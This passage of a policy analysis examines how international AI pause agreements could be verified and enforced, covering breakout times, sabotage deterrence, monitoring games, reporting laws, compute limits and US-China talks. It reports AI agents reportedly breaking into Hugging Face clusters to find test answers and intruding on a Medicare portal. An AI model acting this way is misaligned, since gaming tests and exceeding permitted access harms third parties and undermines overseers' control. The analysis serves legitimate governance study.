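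A country that has paused its own AI program can also restart it. It could do this quickly if its chips had been serving customers during the pause, because it would only have to reassign them. Davidson worries that a country could abandon a pause and redirect a large stock of chips, but such a stock would also help a compliant country respond. The developers would still need a tested method and a team that knew how to use it, and might lose weeks or months if either had lapsed.

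Restarting protects the compliant country's lead but doesn't stop the violator, and it brings back the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. If governments signed because they thought racing was dangerous, they may hesitate to carry out this threat, and a violator might count on that.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They think a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to seek such control. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

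Hendrycks and Khoja describe responses that escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down. They think such attacks are feasible because frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because security at most AI laboratories is poor.

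The threat needs a trigger, and Hendrycks has suggested the moment when thousands of AI systems begin doing AI research without people, which he calls an intelligence recursion. He expects it to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a recursion might happen too fast for anyone to identify and stop it. MIRI adds that acceptable work, such as AI that writes software by itself, is only a short step from a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. No one has observed a recursion, so a government using this trigger would be relying on a forecast for its security.

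Even if the recursion took months, the rival would need to detect it early and with confidence. This is the main argument of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might attack after seeing China stockpile chips that were only meant for a national cloud computing service. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years.

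It is hard to be confident that a suspicious AI project is a real bid for dominance. Suppose that one in 50 large AI projects is such a bid, and that intelligence analysts correctly flag 95% of the real bids but also flag 5% of the harmless projects. Only about 28% of the flagged projects would then be real bids. A government could wait for better evidence, but it would have less time left to respond. The harm from acting on a false alarm depends on the response, ranging from embarrassment after an inquiry to a possible war after a missile strike.

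MIRI also finds a circular step in the proposal. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the threat of sabotage will pressure rivals into accepting inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, which may require the inspections. Progress also comes in small steps, so a rival could approach the line without giving a clear reason to attack. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

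Early warning would be hardest if a little post-training of existing models were enough to reach a dangerous level of capability, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Sabotage also requires the leading projects to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet open enough for rival states to watch and damage them.

Another dispute is over what sabotage would accomplish. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips at the start of a 146-day training run, the remaining chips would finish it about 18 days late. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them,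 though MIRI admits the sample is small.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow progress but not halt it permanently. They warn that projects may become so well protected that covert sabotage no longer works. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined rival, but argue that it could still force the rival to spend money on protection, and that continuing anyway would reveal the rival's intentions. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. The United States has left vague how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down the American power grid.

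The best argument offered for the proposal is that poor visibility and the temptation to attack first come from the race itself and would exist without the proposal. Even if that is true, governments would get no earlier warning. Sabotage looks most useful for gaining time for other responses, and it can do little about a project no one has found. If it delayed a known project by three months, inspectors and diplomats would have three more months to act.

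It could also conflict with other attempts to prevent a war. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. By contrast, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A data center that can survive an attack gives a rival less reason to strike first, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage.

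### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan uses his catch-up calculation in a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. The game shows how much monitoring would deter cheating and whether the countries would pay for it. Each country can pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other fails to respond | 3.2 |
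| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan's payoffs are illustrative, built from assumed values for survival, control over the future, development costs and the risk of catastrophe, without evidence for the first two. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact figures. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0 when it could have had 2.5.

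Monitoring changes this by giving the compliant country a chance to find out and restart. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of a finding within it is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

A violator that the monitors find in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. One that they miss gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than cooperating if

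(1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

This holds when e^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. At Gan's deterrence threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. A 32% risk of exposure is enough to deter the violator, who would gain only 0.7 by succeeding but lose 1.5 if found. With a 12-month window, monitors at this threshold would take an average of 31 months to find a violation.

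Deterrence can need much less monitoring than reliable prevention does, but lighter monitoring gives weak protection if a violator weighs the gamble differently than expected. A government that valued dominance more highly, or doubted the monitors' ability, might go ahead and would probably succeed.

The agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time. As computing power grows during the pause, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Detecting the cheating within ten months would be soon enough at first but too late a year later, even though neither country's best model had changed.

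A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more. In Gan's example, monitoring at rate *m* costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. That limits *m* to about 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months. Cooperation can hold until then, but afterwards the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

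A slow response brings that date forward. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if the compliant country needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 when the response is immediate, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the beginning.

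The outlook is worse for closely matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the assumed cost. They might agree to it if monitoring cost half as much.

All of this depends on a believable threat to restart. In the main example the threat is believable, because the leader does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting while the rival advances (0.6). Gan also tests the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to wait even after discovering a breakout, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At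 the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The game leaves out false findings, so neither country ever restarts because of a false alarm. Gan also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in his calculation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still be first to build AI better than top human experts, because it advances faster after restarting. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something important, such as an attack.

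### The same arithmetic for faster violations

Gan's formula also works for windows of days or hours. The following figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in his paper. For monitors to have at least a 95% chance of a finding in time, 1 − e^(−*mw*) must be at least 0.95, so *mw* must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The mean time to a finding, 1/*m*, must therefore be no more than about a third of the window.

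| Breakout time | Response delay | Response window | Mean time to a finding for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 5.74 months | 2 months | 3.74 months | 1.2 months |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | 7.7 days |
| 1 day | None | 1 day | 8 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 day | 2 days | None | Impossible |

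For a window of a year, monitors need to find violations in about four months on average. Inspectors, informants and satellites could plausibly do that for a large project. For a window of a day, monitors need convincing evidence within about eight hours on average, day or night. A company that hosts a model and records its requests might sometimes be that fast, but outsiders have almost no way to get such evidence in time about a model on a private machine.

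Even detection within a year would be expensive under Gan's assumptions. A 95% chance of detection in 12 months requires 0.25 findings a month, about 4.5 times the most that either country in his example will pay for. At that maximum, the chance is 49%. The two countries would choose to pay for a 95% chance only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of what he assumes.

The formula treats a finding as equally likely at every moment, whereas real inspections often follow a schedule. Suppose inspectors visit once a month and always recognize a violation in progress. They would catch any violation that lasted two months, but would catch a one-day violation only about 3% of the time, and less often if the violator knew the schedule. Continuous records help more than periodic visits against short violations, provided someone reads them soon enough.

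### How long it took to notice incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 indicate how quickly companies notice what their own models are doing. The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a hacking test and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model it used only internally.

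The activities leading up to the attack began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16. An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm on July 19. The company traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and publicly acknowledged responsibility on July 21. OpenAI has since said that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

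| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Main attack from July 8, peak July 11–13 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | 12 days from the start, 7 from the end of the peak |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | June 18 | The US government, on September 10 | 84 days |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | The public, on July 30 | At least 3 months for the earliest |

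The delays in the table measure different things. OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The 84 days for Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, include both the time before anyone noticed the intrusion and the time it then took someone to tell the government. The date of Anthropic's disclosure, July 30, likewise gives little indication of when its staff first knew of the breaches.

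In these incidents, the agents did things their developers had not intended. No treaty forbade what they did, no government had ordered the attacks, and the companies were not hiding a forbidden program from inspectors. A verifier with sensors chosen to detect a particular violation might notice it sooner than a company that did not expect one.

The delays are still discouraging, because the companies had advantages that a foreign verifier would lack. They owned the machines, had access to the records and had strong reasons to find the problem. A treaty verifier would probably see less and might face a violator who deleted records or gave false explanations. Hugging Face recognized the attack before OpenAI knew where it came from, which suggests that victims may sometimes be the quickest source of evidence.

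According to Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. One incident can't establish an average, but if OpenAI's 12 days were the mean time to a finding, the chance of a finding within 13 hours would be about 4%. For a 95% chance, the mean would have to be about 4.3 hours, which is more than 60 times shorter.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

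Laws can shorten the delay between a company discovering an incident and the government learning of it. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, but only two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

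These deadlines would be short enough to allow a response to most slow violations. Fifteen days is about a tenth of a 146-day training run, so a regulator would still have months to respond if the company discovered a forbidden run early. If a thief can put a stolen model to use within a day, even 72 hours is too long. SB 53 may not require a report of such a theft, since its definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of weights only when death or injury results.

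The deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe one occurred. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack the day after tracing it, so most of the delay came before the discovery. A 24-hour reporting rule would not have shortened those 12 days. To reduce that delay, a law would have to set a deadline for companies to review their alarms and records, and regulators would have to check that they met it.

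## Which rules suit slow violations and which suit fast ones

Building a new frontier model takes months and thousands of chips, so a rule against it can rely on catching violators. That approach usually doesn't work for altering or misusing an existing model, so rules against those acts have to make them harder beforehand or limit the harm afterwards.

### Making a breakout slower

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have a coalition led by the United States and China enforce the ban by locating existing chips and tracking new ones. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored site, so a violator would first have to collect chips in secret.

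The draft would also ban some AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give inspectors the same control. Some advances come all at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

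Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data center, so inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could work because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had done forbidden research.

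Critics could object that the draft leaves AI chips in place. If countries dismantled them and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Under the draft, a country that openly left the agreement could start training at once, and with 100,000 H100s it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Scher and colleagues reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough, and that keeping the chips lets people continue to use existing AI.

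It also helps that the draft sets its limit well below the level it treats as dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b took about four or five times as much computing as the draft would allow, so passing the limit would be only the start of a dangerous breakout. But the draft's margin of safety depends on how long the rest would take, which nobody knows.

The "hardwired pause", a proposal from October 2026, would also change what kind of chips factories make. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, for example by building a model's weights into the circuits. Countries would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the proposal, describe it in Mint. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, because an evader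 would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond today's frontier.

Stopping production of frontier AI chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that nobody could build a secret factory for these chips today.

The ten-year estimate is less certain because, as the professors acknowledge, it depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose training such a model takes 300,000 chips today. This table shows how many chips it would take to train it in the same amount of time in later years, at today's rate of progress and at a much slower rate chosen for illustration.

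| Years into the pause | If the computing needed falls threefold a year | If it falls by a third a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 89,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 5,200 |

At today's rate of progress, the pause would fail long before ten years were up. The pause itself would probably slow progress, since fewer people could run large experiments, but a decade-long pause would still seem to need limits on research like those in MIRI's draft.

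Existing chips are the more immediate problem. About 300,000 of them might stay hidden even from two cooperating governments, and a violator that held them all could start training the model in this example on the first day. The professors accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a complete enough count of existing chips.

The hardwired pause would also hinder some fast violations. A chip with the weights built in can't run a fine-tuned version of the model, although its owner could still use the approved version for a forbidden purpose or put it in a better harness. The benefit would come slowly, because flexible chips would remain common for years.

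Any pause may also lead to very fast progress when it ends, if companies have built up computing power they weren't allowed to use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this with a measure of accumulated risk. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to this measure during the pause but subtracts 0.20 afterwards, because the developer spends less time at dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total. The result for early pauses assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to the speed. If it rises faster, catching up after a pause could add risk. The hardwired pause would largely avoid this problem, because the chips made during it couldn't train new models.

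A proposal from September 2026 instead starts with the breakout time, as the Iran deal did. It would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach a dangerous level, defined as AI that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is this long because the estimate could be wrong. If the true breakout time were one year instead of three, governments would still have time to act, but an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months.

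Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting fewer chips or less capable models. They could also adjust the limits later, for example by withdrawing the most capable permitted model if someone leaked a more efficient training method. Under the proposal, governments may have to destroy the weights of some existing models, and its author's instinct is to include GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

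Inspectors can watch a company erase its model weights, but they can't show that no other copy exists. A government that secretly kept a copy would gain an advantage over those that complied. Destroying every closed frontier model would also undo only about four months of progress, because that is how far closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. Repeating that progress could take much longer under strict chip limits, though, and inspectors can count chips. Cutting the number of permitted chips is therefore a more dependable way to lengthen breakout time than destroying weights.

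### Noticing a violation sooner

Plan A, the agreement in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, allows AI to keep improving but requires countries to let others see how. Countries would declare their large data centers, auditors would check what the chips were doing, and AI research would be public. Auditors could then compare each job with published work and ask about any that didn't match.

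A chip shortage would limit how much public research could help a covert project build a new frontier model, but not how much it could help someone modify an existing one. A published method for improving a downloaded model's hacking skills might be useful even to someone with a single server. An agreement could let only inspectors see such methods, though this would make research less open.

Simple rules can also speed up detection. Under the AI Futures Project's simple pause, in which companies would use all their computing to serve customers, auditors wouldn't have to decide which training was acceptable, because any training run would break the rule. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the measures needed to resume training are ready.

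Inspectors inside the companies could enforce more detailed rules. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work records, code and data on chip use, but couldn't change anything. According to the article, they could probably verify limits on post-training and a ban on AI research done by AI, which can't be verified with satellites or chip counts. They would use monitoring systems the companies already have, so inspections could start before new verification hardware is ready.

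In September 2026 Anthropic made a narrower pledge, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that findings followed in November. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He argues that voluntary measures can't ensure that every company complies.

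Evaluators with this access might notice a problem in less than the 12 days OpenAI took to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. They could also update the estimates used to schedule inspections. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier. If development can speed up that much in a year, inspectors may need to shorten the time between checks at the same rate.

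But embedded evaluators can only see what happens inside companies that admit them, so they can't help find a hidden project. Each new person with access to internal systems also creates another way for secrets or weights to leak.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei as saying that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately helping to build its successor and gives people more time to study it. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

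Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If rapid self-improvement took six more generations of models to reach a decisive level, as he supposes it might, the waits would add only 84 days. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait, however, and even a short delay could give evaluators time to find a problem before it affects the next model.

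A company could also break this rule in an afternoon by giving the new model a few research tasks. Satellites and chip counts would not reveal this, but evaluators who read the company's records every day could notice it by the next morning. For violations this fast, access to records matters more than the number of inspectors.

### When catching violators comes too late

The most useful rules against fast violations apply while a company still controls the weights and the accounts through which people use them.

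UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing other companies' software with its own. Keeping the weights in fewer places also reduces the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 2% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be about 40% with five sites and 10% with one.

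No defense is certain to stop every intruder or dishonest employee, and a company has to prevent theft for as long as the weights are dangerous. Good custody makes theft less likely and gives monitors more time to notice an attempt, but governments still need a plan for when weights are stolen.

**Testing before release.** Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release. The earlier checks matter because a thief could steal an unreleased model, and because a model can do harm during internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. He also wants government agencies or licensed organizations to test models, and a regulator to have the power to ban a release.

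Tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. An open-weight model therefore needs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in the best available harness.

**Limiting the release of weights.** A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and the authorities later get 99.9% of them to delete it. The ten remaining copies work as well as the original, and their owners can make more. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

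Once the developer publishes the weights, therefore, no one can control every copy. When deciding whether to publish, the developer has to allow for what other people may later do with the model, including improvements that nobody has invented yet. A forum post, *We need a hardware moratorium now*, argues that no known method can make released weights resist modification. This is right except that filtering training data has had partial success.

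A ban on releasing dangerous weights would be easy to monitor, because a public release is visible within minutes. But no response could undo a release, so the ban would have to work by deterrence. Deterrence is more likely to work on an established company, which has money and a reputation to lose, than on a thief who can publish the weights anonymously. The ban would also have to cover China, whose companies release some of the strongest open-weight models.

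Limits on release would leave the best models with a few companies. The Berkeley professors warn in Mint that under a pause, frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Regulators could reduce that danger by limiting prices or requiring fair access to hosted models, without making anyone publish weights.

A company that hosts a model can vet customers before giving them access to its riskiest abilities, as OpenAI does with security professionals. Vetting happens before a violation, so it doesn't depend on fast detection, though people can get around it with stolen accounts. Similar checks on people who rent chips would be a weaker safeguard against fine-tuning, because an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour at $3 per chip, and an order that small looks like thousands of lawful ones.

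**Defending against the harm.** Software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, and laboratories that sell DNA can refuse suspicious orders. These defenses work even when nobody knows who holds the model. Scher and colleagues doubt that such defenses would be enough. They expect that in some fields, possibly including biological weapons, attacks will be cheap and defense impractical. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers' tools may be ahead for a time.

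If closed models were well guarded and defenders got early access to them, defenders could have roughly four to seven months, the lag on AISI's hacking tests, to find and fix security flaws before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Vaccines and better disease surveillance would probably take longer, so the case for restricting release is stronger for dangerous biology than for hacking.

### Would limits on computing be enough?

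Supporters of limits on computing argue that AI well beyond today's level still requires a lot of computing power. The hardwired pause and most of MIRI's draft depend on this claim. Chips are also easier to control than people or ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily acquire them outside an agreement, but that controls on new chips don't fail completely at any particular number.

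Critics reply that developers can improve models without another huge pretraining run, by using reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or a better harness. They add that a violator needs less computing each year to reach the same level. *The Closing Window* puts new paradigms and inference scaling, which includes using more computation per answer, in the same "Almost Impossible" category as the release of autonomous models. It rates losing the ability to track new chips as only "Difficult".

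The two sides differ on one premise. Supporters assume the next dangerous capability will require a large amount of new training. Critics think existing models may already be close enough for someone to reach it with little additional training.

The evidence so far is mixed on how much the original model matters. OpenAI tried and failed to make gpt-oss dangerous by fine-tuning it, and Cursor moved to training a much larger model. Both suggest that the original model still matters. But changing only the harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

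A limit that counts all training would cover large-scale reinforcement learning, but it would do little to limit fine-tuning, distillation, harnesses and longer reasoning, which may need only a few machines.

Governments could test the disputed premise by giving a skilled team the best permitted model and slightly less computing than the limit allows, then seeing whether the team reaches the forbidden capability. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the test would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100s running at 10% of peak speed. If the team succeeded, the limit would be too high or the permitted model too capable. If it failed, the limit would look adequate for the time being, but governments would have to repeat the test as methods improved.

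Which rules are suitable also depends on when a pause begins. Scher and colleagues want it to start before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training and restricting inference as separate abilities that governments may need, and adds that they may also have to restrict progress in algorithms. Limits on computing therefore protect best against capabilities far beyond any existing model, and they protect less as permitted models approach the dangerous level.

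### Secrets and shared interests

Inspectors checking the most detailed rules would also see the most secrets. An American company that let Chinese inspectors read its code and messages might lose methods that cost billions of dollars to develop, and a Chinese company would have the same fear about American inspectors. Read-only access prevents sabotage but doesn't stop inspectors from remembering what they read.

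Scher and colleagues list leaked secrets among the drawbacks of their agreement, but accept them to avoid a race to superintelligence. A government that thinks the danger is smaller may reasonably decide otherwise. It might accept chip counts, which reveal relatively little, and refuse access to messages and code. It could then verify limits on large training runs but not on post-training.

Monitoring also gives a government more power over its own people, because it would need records of who uses chips and who does AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think superintelligence would be worse, and warn that it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

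Verification lets each government confirm that the other is complying, which is useful only if both prefer the agreement to a race. Even perfect verification wouldn't give them a reason to sign. The Berkeley professors argue that a country tempted to cheat should remember that it will deal with its rival again, and that the losses from a collapsed agreement may outweigh the immediate gains from cheating. In Gan's game, the countries cooperate for a similar reason, but only because he assumes that both prefer a mutual pause to a race.

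It isn't clear that this is true of the United States and China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that leading Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes first and that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, another participant, favored safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

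An agreement between the United States and China would eventually have to cover other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

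As of early December 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments are discussing AI risks but have announced no limits on AI development and no system for verifying such limits. In September they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

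The channel could shorten the time it takes to detect accidents, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. It won't reveal a deliberate violation, because the violator would have to report itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

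On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wallstreetcn's Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that the November talks would cover how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. Agreeing on what counts as a serious risk would be a useful first step, since the two countries can't verify a limit they define differently.

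Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

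A rule that a person must approve an attack would be among the hardest to verify. The approval happens inside a military command in a few minutes, and counting chips or data centers would not reveal whether it took place. The two governments have found it easier to agree on this principle, which neither can check, than on limits to large training runs, which inspectors could check much better.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there seems to be no published account of its results. Trump and Xi were expected to meet in early December for the fourth time this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Meanwhile, on November 16, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

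In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would address fast violations while governments can still prevent them. They would also need less trust than inspections of each other's data centers, because each government could enforce them on its own companies.

Informal meetings between experts may lead to agreements between governments. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), years of such meetings helped produce the 2024 agreement between US and Chinese leaders that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's plan would also begin gradually, with measures to build confidence and share information before any limits on training. The current talks could become a first step of that kind, but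 neither government has committed to the next step.
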